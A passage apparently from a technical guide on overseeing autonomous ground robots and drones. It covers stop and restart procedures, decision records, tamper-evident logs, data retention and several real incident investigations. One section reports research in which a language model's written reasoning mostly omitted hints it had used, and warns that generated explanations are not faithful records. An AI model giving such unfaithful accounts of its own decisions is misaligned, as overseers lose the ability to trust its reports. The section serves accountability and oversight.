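The last row resembles a rule at Wilpinjong, where a dozer could make up to 12 passes without intervention before an operator had to reconnect to it. The rule ensured that someone selected each dozer from time to time, but it didn't prevent the collision, because an excavator can arrive between checks. Periodic checks are good for catching slow problems, such as a dirty lens or a robot drifting off its route.

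### Stopping a machine from the ground

People on site can often see danger before the control room does, so they need a way to stop the machine themselves. At Wilpinjong, the excavator's operator tried to radio the control room after the first impact, but the channel was busy. By the time he got through on another channel, the dozer had stopped by itself. He had no other way to stop it, according to the NSW Resources Regulator.

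ISO 17757, the mining standard, describes two kinds of stop. The *all-stop* lets the person in the control room halt every machine she controls. The *remote stop* is a separate device that lets someone on site halt all machines within a set range. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2017), the first edition, requires the remote stop only if the risk assessment shows it is needed. After either stop, a person has to act before a machine can move again. Suppliers should also state the expected and maximum delay before the brakes engage. The current edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), remained in force after a review in 2024.

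If a stop device takes up to 2 seconds to engage the brakes, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second can travel 3 metres before it starts to slow. It then stops after a total of up to 4.1 metres on dry gravel or 5.25 metres on wet gravel. A worker standing 3 metres in front of it would therefore need to move out of its path as well as press the stop button.

After the collision, Wilpinjong required everyone entering the dozer area to carry a device that stops all the dozers within 400 metres. It also fitted the excavator with a tracking system that alerts people when a dozer comes within 25 metres and stops the dozer at 20. The mine then decided it no longer needed the banks of earth that had separated the machines. The new arrangement is better than radio calls, but it makes the people in the area more dependent on electronics. On the day of the collision, a damaged sensor had already disabled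 the excavator's older tracking system. The mine now checks the new systems before operations start. A power company with fewer technicians on site would benefit from keeping a physical barrier too.

A stop device is of little use if people hesitate to press it. *Stop-work authority*, the rule that anyone may stop a machine, has to extend to temporary workers and landowners as well as the crew leader. Managers also have to accept that some stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

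When a robot has been stopped because someone was in the way, the supervisor may restart it once the crew leader reports that the area is clear. A robot suspended for behaving dangerously still needs the approval of the head of field operations before it can be restarted.

### Entering an area where machines run

Western Australia has many driverless mining trucks, and its Department of Mines and Petroleum has published a code of practice for autonomous mining, *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015). It recommends separating autonomous machines from people and crewed vehicles where possible, controlling entry and exit points, and managing every switch between autonomous and manual operation. Emergency teams should learn how the system works before they enter, and may need an escort from the autonomous mining team. The code excludes drones and remote operations centres,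 so the power company can use its rules for the track but has to write its own for the control room.

A power company usually can't close a farm track to the public the way a mine can close its roads, but it can at least have each crew sign in by radio before starting work, give its location and the number of people, and wait until the supervisor confirms that she has blocked robots from that stretch. At Wilpinjong, the excavator's operator discussed his afternoon's work with the control room after lunch, but nobody went over where each dozer was. He believed the dozers had all moved to the other end of the site.

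An operator also has to count everyone who might enter the area, not just drivers, because it will not give stop devices to people it overlooks. In *Escondida mine union warns of self-driving truck accidents*, Cambero, Siniawski and colleagues report a dispute in Chile after an autonomous truck hit a mechanical shovel, with no reported injuries. BHP, which runs the mine, said it had completely eliminated people's exposure when material is moved in the pit. The head of the union replied that workers still maintain the roads in the area.

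When the crew and the control room disagree, the simplest rule is that "stop" takes priority over "go", whoever gives the instruction. A supervisor whose screen shows an empty track must not overrule a worker who has stopped the robot, because the worker may have seen a child behind a hedge. If the robot is on a rail crossing, it should still obey the stop device, and the supervisor should call the railway immediately.

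### When an intervention causes harm

An intervention can create a new danger if the person intervening doesn't know who else it affects. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift when the control room directed an autonomous truck to turn right and loop round to line up under an excavator. The junction existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. The driver of a water cart coming the other way didn't know that the truck would turn. The truck detected the cart but, at about 40 km/h, couldn't avoid a collision, and the driver suffered minor injuries.

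The details match an accident that Canadian Mining Journal's *SAFETY* describes at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, the year before Western Australia introduced its code. The water cart had a display showing the truck's path, but the driver wasn't fully aware of it at the time. The power company's supervisor should therefore tell the crews on a new route that the robot is being redirected, and get a reply, before it sets off.

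People can also start a machine by accident while trying to make it safe. In 2021, a communications trailer failed at another Western Australian mine and some vehicles lost their connection. The system kept a protective zone around each of them, which caused two autonomous trucks nearby to stop. These two trucks were still connected, but staff assumed that they were not and sent two people to board them and drive them away manually.

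While the two people were climbing aboard, someone deactivated the last of the missing vehicles. This removed the protective zone, and the trucks sounded their horns twice and resumed their previous task. One person got into the cab and took control, and the other moved out of the way as the second truck drove past. DMIRS's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021), from the state's mining regulator at the time, notes that the trucks had been waiting in "exception mode" and that nobody had suspended them. It adds that earlier communication faults may have made staff less wary.

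A stationary machine is therefore safe to approach only if it can't restart by itself or on a remote command. ISO 17757 calls this state *approach mode*. A machine in this mode won't move until someone on board acts, and the standard requires it to show that it is in the mode. The power company could fit each robot with a key switch that cuts the drive and turns on a white light. The first crew member to reach the robot would turn the key and keep it until everyone had left. Staff still need to follow such a procedure every time. In December 2025, a worker in British Columbia boarded an autonomous haul truck without the required protection, according to the Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2025).

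### Handing control back

Restarting a machine needs as much care as stopping it, because the person who restarts it may be kilometres away. The Western Australian code lists remote restarting without adequate awareness of the surroundings as a risk. Under the code, a mine must report a machine that starts without an "all clear" or fails to stop on command, but not one that fails to start. The power company should likewise investigate every failed stop, even if nobody was nearby.

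Suppose a supervisor has taken over robot 9 and driven it six metres out of a gateway. She can hand control back as follows.

1. She stops the robot and checks that its software has the right position, since wheelspin during the manoeuvre may have confused it.
2. She deletes the old task. The trucks in the 2021 near miss moved because they still had one.
3. The crew leader confirms that the cause of the stop has gone and that everyone is clear, and turns the key back if anyone used it.
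4. The supervisor sends a new task, and the robot shows her the route it intends to take.
5. She approves the route and gives a separate start command. The robot sounds a warning and waits ten seconds before moving.
6. She watches it as far as the next pole before turning to another machine.

After a person resets a stop button, the machine must still wait for the start command in step 5. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, requires that the reset be deliberate and that it only permit a restart, not cause one.

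Before a drone resumes autonomous flight, it should be in a steady hover and have enough battery for the new task and the trip home. If the supervisor can't confirm both, she should land it at the nearest checked landing spot and leave the rest of the inspection for another flight.

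## Recording what the machine did and why

A supervisor may follow every step for restarting robot 9, but a month later nobody can confirm it unless the company kept a record. The record has to make sense to someone who wasn't there, such as an insurer or a new engineer, so the company should choose fields that answer the questions this reader will ask.

### A decision record for the fallen cable

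The table lists the reader's questions, with answers for the robot that stopped at the fallen cable. We assume that this was robot 14 and that the head of field operations had lowered the threshold for a possible cable to 0.2 after the storm.

| Question | Fields | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine, doing what? | Record number, machine, authorisation, time | No. 873; robot 14; inspection of poles 1 to 62, north track; 08:12:41 |
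| What did it sense? | Pictures, lidar scan, speed, sensor faults | Front camera, 5 seconds before and after; lidar echo 11 metres ahead; 1.5 metres per second; no faults |
| How did the software interpret it? | Labels with scores, estimated position | Thin object: branch 0.48, cable 0.41; 30 metres past pole 23 |
| Which options did it weigh? | Options, with the reason for rejecting each | Continue: rejected, cable score above threshold. Detour: none mapped. Stop and withdraw: chosen |
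| What did it do? | Commands and measured movement | Stopped after 1.9 metres; sent an alert at 08:12:44; reversed 15 metres; parked on the verge at 08:13:20 |
| Which software ran? | Versions and settings | Driving software 6.2; map of 3 March; cable threshold 0.2 |
| What did people see? | Alerts and pictures on the screen, with their age | Supervisor opened the alert at 08:12:58; three pictures, the newest 14 seconds old |
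| What did people say and do? | Messages and commands, with the sender's post | 08:13:31, supervisor locks the robot. 08:14, to network engineer: "Cable near pole 23, can't tell if it's live." 08:31, engineer isolates the line. 09:09, crew leader: "Tested dead, track clear, all of us on the bank." 09:11, supervisor sends the start command |

The robot stopped because a manager had decided that a score of 0.2 was enough, even though the software rated the object as more likely to be a branch than a cable. Without a record of that threshold, the stop would look like a mistake.

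The options field will sometimes be empty. Some planners score several paths and pick the best, but a neural network that turns pictures directly into steering commands has no list of options to save. In that case, the company should leave the field blank rather than invent a list later, and should keep the inputs and the exact software version so that engineers can rerun the decision.

The supervisor's screen is the easiest part to forget, because the robot can log what it sent but not what her screen showed. The control-room software should log which machine she had open, which pictures it displayed and how old they were, and which alarms she had muted. This log takes much less space than filming the screen, but to rebuild her view from it, the company must also keep the version of the software she was using. Neither a log nor a film shows where she was looking. In the Austin school bus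 case, investigators know that the remote agent answered "No", but it is hard to judge that answer without the picture the agent had at that moment.

The company also needs records of moments when nothing seemed to happen. A robot that mistakes a cable for a tyre mark doesn't raise an exception, so a system that saves only exceptions would have no record of this serious error. The robot should write a short record at every pole and every change of plan, and keep a continuous log and video in between.

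### What the rules require

None of the main rules that might apply to the company's machines requires a record as full as this.

| | Proposed US Part 108 | EU Machinery Regulation | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | Drones flying beyond visual line of sight | Machinery whose safety systems have self-evolving behaviour; part of the duty covers machinery generally | High-risk AI systems |
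| Start date | Final rule due by 7 December 2026 | 20 January 2027 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| Main content | Flight details, staff, faults, maintenance, training | Safety-related decisions; versions of safety software | Events that help people identify risks and monitor the system |
| Retention | Reportedly 24 months for flight records | 1 year for decisions, 5 years for software versions | At least 6 months |
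| Main omissions | The machine's reasons; the coordinator's screen and messages | The supervisor's screen and messages | A list of fields for most systems, including anything on screens |

Under Part 108, a drone operator would record each flight's time, purpose, path and landing place, along with the aircraft and staff assigned to it, according to the FAA fact sheet. An investigator could use these records to find out where a drone went and who was on duty, but not why it made a particular turn. Even finding out which software was running could involve three companies, because manufacturers would keep the configuration documents, and the data services that help separate drones would keep records of their own software revisions.

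The 24-month figure comes from Drone Industry Review's *Privacy Safeguards and the FAA's New Logging Rules* (2025), an unsigned blog post, so operators should check it against the final rule. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that a senior transport department official said the final rule will closely resemble what is already public, so they can reasonably plan for the proposed records now.

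The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring a record of why a machine acted. Where a safety system has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on its safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year. It is less clear whether this covers a neural network that the manufacturer trained and then froze. The separate five-year duty covers safety software uploaded after the sale and "interventions", which seems to mean changes to the software rather than a supervisor pressing stop. Both sets of data are only for showing a national authority, at its reasoned request, that the machine complies. The rules give the farmer with the damaged van no right to see the data, and an operator that wants access should write it into the purchase contract.

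The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, and those logs must record who verified each match. The Act does not similarly require logs to record which supervisor told a robot to proceed, although that decision may matter just as much.

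### The ethical black box and IEEE 7001

In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot should carry an *ethical black box*, the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) says that if a robot has software that checks its actions against ethical rules, the box would record the software's internal states as well as the robot's movements, so that an investigator could trace how the software reached a wrong decision. The paper leaves open what to record, how often, for how long, and how to protect privacy.

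Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) answer some of these questions in a later draft, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, which sets out a recording format for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the box, so the box can't interfere with the robot. One record describes the robot and must include contact details for a responsible person. The others contain measurements, pictures, typed or spoken commands, and the robot's decisions. When the storage is full, the newest record overwrites the oldest.

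Most of the useful fields are optional, including the one for decisions. That field holds a four-digit code and, if the manufacturer wants, a reason. In the draft's example, a robot turns left and the recorded reason is "obstacle detected". This is enough for a toy robot in a laboratory, but no one could learn from it why robot 14 withdrew instead of going round.

The suggested timing is also too slow for outdoor work. By default, the box saves movements and short-range sensor readings every 2 seconds and may save camera pictures every 10. In 2 seconds, the power company's robot covers 3 metres and a drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 30 metres. The draft also has no field for a remote supervisor's screen, which is understandable because a social robot is usually in the same room as its user.

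*Deploying Robots in Everyday Environments* (2022) describes a physical recorder with its own power supply, so it can keep working when the robot's battery fails. The recorder converts messages from different robots into one format, and engineers adapt it to a new robot mainly by changing a configuration file and adding filters for new types of data. This would suit a company that owns machines from several manufacturers.

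Researchers have tried the ethical black box in staged accidents with real equipment. In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024), volunteers acted out an accident involving a wearable robot, and other volunteers interviewed the witnesses and compared their accounts with the logs. Staging an accident is a good way to find fields missing from the logs before anyone gets hurt, but it can't show how the recorder or the witnesses would perform after a real one.

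IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering body IEEE, grades an autonomous system's transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert advisers. A robot that explains what it is doing but keeps no log can therefore score well for users and badly for investigators. A buyer can ask for a particular level for investigators, then use the ethical black box draft as a starting point for the log's fields.

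### Making changes to the log visible

After an accident, several people may have a reason to edit the log and may also have the password they need to do so. A *hash chain* makes such edits visible. A hash function turns any file into a short string of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. In a chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

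In a simplified version of the arithmetic, each entry is a number made up of the time and a one-digit code, where 1 means "alert sent", 2 means "robot locked" and 3 means "start command". The system calculates each hash by multiplying the previous hash by 31, adding the entry, and taking the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, it uses 0 as the previous hash.

Suppose also that the supervisor had taken until 08:23 to lock the robot, and that someone later changes this to 08:13.

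| Entry | Original number | Original hash | Altered number | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sent, 08:12 | 8121 | 145 | 8121 | 145 |
| Robot locked, 08:23 | 8232 | 763 | 8132 | 663 |
| Start command, 09:11 | 9113 | 862 | 9113 | 753 |

If the person changes only the time, the entry's hash becomes 663, which doesn't match the stored 763. But if they also replace the stored hash and every later one, the log will look consistent. To catch this, the company has to send the latest hash regularly to an outside party, such as its insurer. The insurer would then hold 862 while the altered log ends in 753, and the mismatch would show that the log had been changed.

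The toy function has only 997 possible results, so a forger could soon find a false entry with the right hash. SHA-256, a hash function in common use, has about 10^77 possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash. The checksum in the ethical black box draft lacks this protection because it is non-cryptographic. It can detect a damaged file but can't stop someone who edits the record and calculates a new checksum.

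Anyone who controls the log can still rewrite entries made since the last outside copy. If the company sends a hash every ten minutes, up to ten minutes of entries are unprotected, and more when a robot loses its link. The company should also send a hash immediately after any exception or intervention. A SHA-256 hash is only 32 bytes, so sending extra ones uses little bandwidth.

A hash chain shows that nobody changed an entry after the outside party received the hash, but not that the entry was true when the software wrote it. The MK30 delivery drones that cut their motors in mid-air had a false altitude reading, which a chain would have preserved. A supervisor can also type "track clear" without having asked the crew. Eide and Holt acknowledge a similar limit in their proposal to put hashes of robot assessments on a blockchain, since a hash can't show whether the assessor was competent.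 The best check on a false entry is a record from a separate source, such as the crew's radio channel or the network's fault data.

### When two clocks disagree

An investigator who combines logs from a robot and a control room may get the order of events wrong, because each has its own clock and the robot's might be, for example, 2 seconds fast.

| Event | True time | Clock | Logged time |
|---|---|---|---|
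| Robot warns of a drop ahead | 10:04:10.0 | Robot's, 2 seconds fast | 10:04:12.0 |
| Supervisor marks the ground as drivable | 10:04:11.2 | Control room's, correct | 10:04:11.2 |

The warning came 1.2 seconds before the command, which suggests that the supervisor ignored it. The combined log wrongly places the warning 0.8 seconds after the command, making her look blameless. Investigators need the screen log to judge her fairly, because 1.2 seconds is barely enough time for a warning to appear and for her to read it.

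A machine can measure its clock error by exchanging messages with a reference clock. It notes when it sends a request (*t*₁) and receives the reply (*t*₄), and the reference clock notes when the request arrives (*t*₂) and the reply leaves (*t*₃). The correction is:

((*t*₂ − *t*₁) + (*t*₃ − *t*₄)) ÷ 2

Suppose the robot sends its request at 10.00 seconds on its own clock. The control room receives it at 8.05 and replies at 8.06 on the control room's clock, and the reply reaches the robot at 10.11 on the robot's clock. The correction to the robot's clock is (−1.95 − 2.05) ÷ 2, or −2 seconds.

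The formula assumes that both messages take equally long. If one direction takes 300 milliseconds and the other 80, as Motional reported for its remote assistance, the result is off by 110 milliseconds. Satellite time is more precise where the signal is good. The robot should log each clock correction and its likely error, so that investigators can tell whether a 50-millisecond gap between records could be due to clock error.

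The company can also establish the order of alerts and commands without relying on clocks. It can number every alert and tag each command with the number of the latest alert on the supervisor's screen. If her command carries the warning's number, the warning was on her screen before she sent the command.

The ethical black box draft from Winfield and colleagues requires both the robot's time and the recorder's, so any difference between them is visible. In its example log, a "Run" command has the same time as an earlier "Halt", although the records on either side of it are about 11 seconds later. The wrong time is probably a copying error, and it does no harm because the record's position in the sequence still gives the order.

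### How much to store, and for how long

Storage only loosely limits what the company can keep. If all 40 machines run for 6 hours a day, they produce 864,000 seconds of data daily. Video at 2 Mbit/s, or 0.25 MB a second, takes up 216 GB a day. Structured logs of the scores, positions, commands and messages add 4.3 GB a day at 5 kB a second. Keeping both for a year takes about 80 TB, which a power company can afford.

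The stronger reason to delete video is privacy. A robot on a farm track films walkers, the farmer's children and visitors to the house at the end of the lane, none of whom agreed to be filmed. Drone logs are sensitive even without pictures. Drone Industry Review points out that detailed flight paths linked to customers' names can reveal where people live and who is paying for a service. Yang and colleagues treat data minimisation, the principle of keeping no more data than necessary, as largely the same for physical machines as for other software. But it is harder to apply when most of the people in the data have never used the product.

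Deleting records too early also causes problems, as airlines have found. Cockpit voice recorders once had to keep only the last two hours of audio, and the FAA's *25 Hr CVR NPRM Issuance* describes how recorders overwrote the part that investigators needed. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) raises the minimum to 25 hours.

A reasonable rule is to keep each kind of data for as long as someone might take to first ask about it, or for the legal minimum if that is longer. A farmer might find a broken gate three weeks after a robot passed, so 30 days is a sensible period for routine video.

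| Data | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Routine video and radio recordings | 30 days | Covers damage that people find within a few weeks |
| Three minutes around each exception or intervention | 1 year | Allows comparison across seasons; matches the EU period for safety decisions |
| Decision records and structured logs | 2 years | Covers the period reported for US flight records |
| Software versions and settings | 5 years after installation, or longer if still in use | Covers the EU period for safety software |
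| Everything about an incident | Until inquiries and claims end | Any supervisor or crew leader can order this; only the general counsel can lift it |

The second row is practical too. At 60 requests an hour, the machines send 360 requests in a six-hour day, and three minutes of video for each totals about 16 GB. To protect bystanders, the robots can blur faces and number plates before sending routine video, and keep the original only for exceptions.

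The company can delete a video without breaking the hash chain if each entry contains the video's hash instead of the video itself. Short text, such as a name, needs more care because anyone could hash every name on the staff list and see which one matches. The software should add a long random number to the text before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

Workers need protection as well, since these records include a supervisor's voice, her screen and her reaction times. The company can identify her in the structured logs by post and shift, store the rota separately and record everyone who looks her up. It should also agree not to use the recordings for routine performance reviews. US rules bar the FAA from using cockpit voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. If a supervisor expects her manager to replay every hesitation, she may start having difficult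 conversations on her own phone, and the company will lose the messages it most needs.

### Why a generated explanation is not a record

Some robots can now use a language model to answer questions about their own behaviour. Suppose the head of field operations asks robot 14 why it stopped, and the answer is, "I detected a power cable that might have been live." There was a cable, but the decision record shows that the software had rated a branch as more likely and stopped the robot because of the threshold he had set. If he believed the explanation, he might think the detector was better than it is and raise the threshold.

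When someone asks a model why a robot stopped, the model writes its answer after the event, using the question and whatever data it received. If separate software controls the robot, the model has no access to the calculation that led to the stop unless the log contains it. Even if the same model made the decision, its answer comes from a new calculation that may not follow the same steps as the first.

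Experiments with text questions support this caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the right answer into multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the reasoning it wrote before answering mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time. Newer models may do better, but an explanation written after a decision has an even weaker connection to it.

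Eide and Holt want certified robots to summarise their reasons after acting, and propose testing whether those reasons are consistent with the robot's behaviour. In their example, a robot reports that it chose route B because an obstacle blocked route A, and that it notified the nursing station at 02:14:37. An auditor can use the log to confirm the obstacle and the time of the message, but this doesn't establish that the robot chose route B because of the obstacle, since it might have taken that route anyway.

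Engineers can test an explanation of why a robot stopped by replaying the decision. They load the saved sensor data into the same software version with the same settings and check that the robot stops again. Then they change one thing at a time. If they raise the threshold from 0.2 to 0.5 and the robot drives on, the threshold made the difference. If it still stops, something else was enough to stop it. A replay can fail if the software made random choices that nobody saved, or if the supplier has withdrawn the model, so the company should save the model's original output along with its inputs.

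Generated explanations can still help an engineer find the right record among thousands. The company should store them in a separate field, with the name of the model and the time it wrote them. If a model wrote text before the robot moved and the planner used it, that text belongs in the decision record itself, because it was an input to the action.

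## Investigating incidents and auditing ordinary work

Suppose one of the power company's robots stops for a possible cable near pole 44, starts its fallback and reverses. A line worker is standing on the track behind it with his back turned, and the robot runs over and breaks his foot. The company has to find out why, using logs that the robot may soon overwrite and people's memories, which will soon change. It should investigate in this order.

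1. *Make the scene safe.* A colleague cuts the robot's drive and calls an ambulance. The supervisor parks every other robot near a crew, because they all run the same software.
2. *Preserve the records.* Nobody restarts the robot, since that could overwrite its last minutes or install an update. The shift leader blocks the deletion of video, radio recordings and screen logs, and asks the software supplier to keep its copies.
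3. *Notify.* The company tells the worker's family, the manufacturer, the insurer and any regulator entitled to a report what it knows, what it doesn't know yet, and when they will hear more.
4. *Build one timeline.* An investigator interviews the worker, his colleague and the supervisor separately, then sets their accounts beside the logs.
5. *Test the explanations* by replay, simulation or a staged run.
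6. *Separate cause from blame.* The investigator establishes what happened, and somebody else decides later whether anyone deserves discipline.
7. *Fix the cause*, with a temporary measure on the same day if necessary.
8. *Confirm the fix.* The case stays open until someone who didn't design the fix has tested it.

The interviews should come before anyone watches the video, because afterwards people find it hard to separate what they remember from what they have just seen. The worker says he had been standing there for about a minute, but the rear camera shows him on the track for only four seconds. The investigator keeps both in the timeline, since the worker may have spent the rest of that minute on the verge.

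According to the robot's log, its software checked the track behind it, found it empty, and began to reverse at half a metre per second. Seventeen seconds later, the worker stepped out two metres behind it. Either the rear lidar had failed, the software hadn't recognised him as an obstacle, or it had stopped checking. The lidar hadn't failed, because the saved data contains echoes from him throughout the four seconds the robot took to cover those two metres. The software can also recognise him, because when engineers simulate the run with him already on the track, the robot doesn't move. It must therefore have checked only once, before setting off. That isn't enough for a 15-metre reverse, which takes 30 seconds, long enough for a person to walk 42 metres.

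A replay is reliable only until the changed software makes the robot move differently. After that, the recorded images no longer match what its cameras would have shown, and engineers need a simulation or a staged run with a dummy.

The manufacturer wrote a check that ran only once, the company's staged exceptions never included a person stepping in behind a reversing robot, and nobody had told the crew that the robots reverse. An investigator who stopped after finding that the worker wasn't looking would have missed these causes.

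That afternoon the company turns off reversing near crews. The manufacturer later supplies a software release that checks throughout the manoeuvre, and the company tests it with a dummy that appears at different moments, in daylight, darkness and rain. For three months an engineer reads the record of every reversal, partly to catch new problems, such as a robot stopping for a sheep while still on a rail crossing.

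### Reporting duties for drones and ground robots

Under the current Part 107, a drone pilot must report to the FAA within ten days any serious injury, or damage of more than $500 to anything other than the drone. The proposed Part 108 would also require reports of many events in which nobody gets hurt, according to the FAA fact sheet. US federal law has no comparable list of reportable events for ground robots.

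| Event | Drone under proposed Part 108 | Ground robot on a US service track |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control or communication | Report to the FAA | No general duty |
| Unplanned or precautionary landing, or the equivalent stop | Report to the FAA | No general duty |
| Malfunction that takes the machine into an unauthorised area | Report to the FAA | No general duty |
| Property damage above $500 | Report to the FAA | No general duty |
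| Security breach that causes loss of control | Report to the FAA | No duty specific to robots |
| Employee killed or admitted to hospital | Report to OSHA, the workplace regulator, within 8 hours of a death or 24 hours of an admission | The same |
| Member of the public seriously injured | Notify the NTSB immediately, under existing rules | No general duty |

State law may add duties, for example after a collision on a public road. But if the hospital sets the line worker's broken foot and sends him home, the company only has to enter the injury in its own records. In Britain, it would have to report the fracture to the safety regulator, as well as any accident at work that sends a member of the public to hospital for treatment.

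The EU's AI Act will require reports of serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The company using the system must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities, and the provider normally has at most 15 days to file its own report. The requirement may not cover an inspection robot that breaks someone's foot, because the robot may not count as high-risk.

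The power company can close most of this gap itself by applying the drone list to its ground robots and sending the reports to its own safety manager. It should also copy the FAA's proposal that operators report each drone's flight hours. Without the hours, a regulator can't distinguish ten lost links in 100 hours from ten in 10,000, which is much less worrying.

### Docklands, July 2023

On 14 July 2023, 427 of 500 display drones ended up in Victoria Harbour in Melbourne within minutes of taking off. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's investigation report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025), found that the wind had exceeded what the drones could handle.

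The manufacturer's wind limit was 8 metres per second. The last reading at ground level, 13 minutes before launch, was 7, and the pilot in command knew the wind was probably stronger at show height. Twenty seconds after the launch command, the control screen showed 9.9 metres per second, and 85 drones had reported errors. The swarm hovered near the launch site for about another half a minute before it moved out over the water, where the wind reached 18.5. The pilot ordered the drones to hold position, but their motors weren't strong enough, even at full power.

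The wind speed was in the top right corner of the screen throughout the flight, but neither pilot knew it was there. The manufacturer had added it in a new software version a few months earlier, the company had given no formal training on that version, and no alarm sounded when the wind passed the limit. The pilot told investigators they would probably have ended the show if they had noticed the figure. By the four-part test, the pilot had the authority and some time to act, but lacked the information even though it was on the screen.

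ATSB investigators settled most of this with a screen recording that the company's checklist required the pilot to start. The recording also captured voices near the laptop, and investigators read the wind speed off it at five-second intervals. Footage from the city's security cameras showed the drones in the same positions as the recording did, which ruled out false satellite signals. The recording contained no unexplained commands, which made a hijacking unlikely.

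The flight logs were weaker evidence on their own. The company could download them only from drones that had stayed out of the water, which were at most 73 of the 500 and were presumably the least affected. The manufacturer then analysed its own product's logs. Its conclusion that the wind was too strong is convincing mainly because the screen and the cameras support it.

Even a careful timeline can contain an ambiguous number. The investigators' wind readings include a gust of 29 knots at 17:54, nearly twice the drones' limit. In their summary of the recording, the pilot mentions gusts of 29 km/h in the same minute, which is exactly the limit. These may be two different observations, but anyone building a timeline should write down the unit the speaker used.

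The recording also shows the pressure on the pilot. The harbour was closed for only 15 minutes, the client wanted an answer, and the company's new chief executive had travelled to watch. The copilot, who was also the company's chief pilot, kept saying that conditions were fine. A minute before launch, the copilot read out the last checklist item, which asked how confident the pilot felt. The pilot answered "Terrified" and launched. The question was a good one, but no answer required anyone to stop the launch.

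The investigators also found that the pilot had set the show to reach 126 metres, above the permitted 120, and had left only 47 to 54 metres between the show and a public jetty instead of the required 70. They listed these breaches separately because they increased the risk but didn't cause the accident. The power company should also separate such breaches from causes, because otherwise investigators tend to treat the breach that is easiest to prove as the cause.

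The drone company now flies a test drone to measure the wind, uses two approved pilots and has set points in the launch at which the crew must decide whether to continue. The investigators closed the wind-check issue. They kept the training issue open because the company had no written process for the next update, although the pilots had since studied the software in detail. They also recommended an alarm for excessive wind, which the manufacturer had said was technically possible but had not promised to add.

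The final report appeared two years and a day after the accident, so an operator can't wait for official findings before it makes changes. Recommendations to one company also don't bind the rest of the industry. Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound* reports that another drone show crashed at the Vivid Sydney festival in 2026, and quotes a witness who said a drone fell within metres of people. That crash may have had a quite different cause.

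### Orlando, December 2024

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes problems during the hurried set-up of the Orlando holiday show where a drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. About five of the 500 drones failed to accept their launch data, and the crew got all of them onto the network only five minutes before showtime. The crew then restarted the whole fleet and removed two drones that still had faults. At lift-off the drones didn't rise in even layers, and they began to collide as they moved to their first positions.

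According to the final findings, as summarised in WFTV's *NTSB* (2026), the centre of the show was 5 metres from where it should have been, so the software gave drones the wrong flight paths. The show was also turned by about 7 degrees. A turn of that size moves a point 150 metres from the centre by about 18 metres, which matches the 59-foot shift towards the spectators. When the crew adjusted the centre, the change reached only 498 of the 500 drones.

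Twelve days earlier the company, Sky Elements, had cut the geofence's buffer from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. The geofence gave less protection than the company intended, apparently because the larger buffer let a drone stray further before the fence took effect.

Data from the drones revealed the errors. Each drone carried a memory card, and the company found the 7-degree rotation when it reviewed the logs. The NTSB didn't travel to Orlando. The company recovered about 42 of the affected drones, whose cards went to the NTSB's laboratory, and police recovered one more. The company under investigation therefore handled most of the physical evidence before the NTSB received it. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the evidence, and the company itself reported the rotation. But an operator that wants outsiders to trust its evidence should have someone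 else present when it collects the cards.

The board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the show's centre over the actual launch site. WFTV also reports a finding of insufficient oversight. The oversight finding is more useful to other operators because it explains why nobody caught the mistake. Sky Elements proposed allowing more time on site and having its chief pilot or a deputy verify every step before a show.

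A later FAA waiver lets a second certified pilot make such checks remotely, according to Sky Elements' *Drone Light Show Alliance Launches First Industry Standards for Safe, Compliant Operations* (2026). A remote pilot can easily confirm that two settings match, but the Orlando error was a mismatch between the settings and the actual layout on the ground, so the pilot also needs the measured positions of the drones on the launch grid.

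The FAA suspended a pilot's licence in 2025 for several safety violations at the show, before the NTSB published its probable cause in September 2026. A regulator can punish a breach while investigators, who need not decide on a punishment, are still working out what happened. Australia also separates these roles. Its transport investigators don't apportion blame, and a Department of Infrastructure briefing refers questions about Docklands to the aviation regulator, which was running its own investigation.

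### Cruise, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, lost its driverless taxi permits in California partly because of what it told regulators after a collision. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over, as described earlier, and dragged her about six metres.

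By the next morning more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to review its response. Staff met several regulators that day. They planned to rely on a video to show the dragging and didn't mention it aloud. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles later said Cruise hadn't shown it the part with the dragging, which Cruise disputed. The first written reports to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, also left the dragging out.

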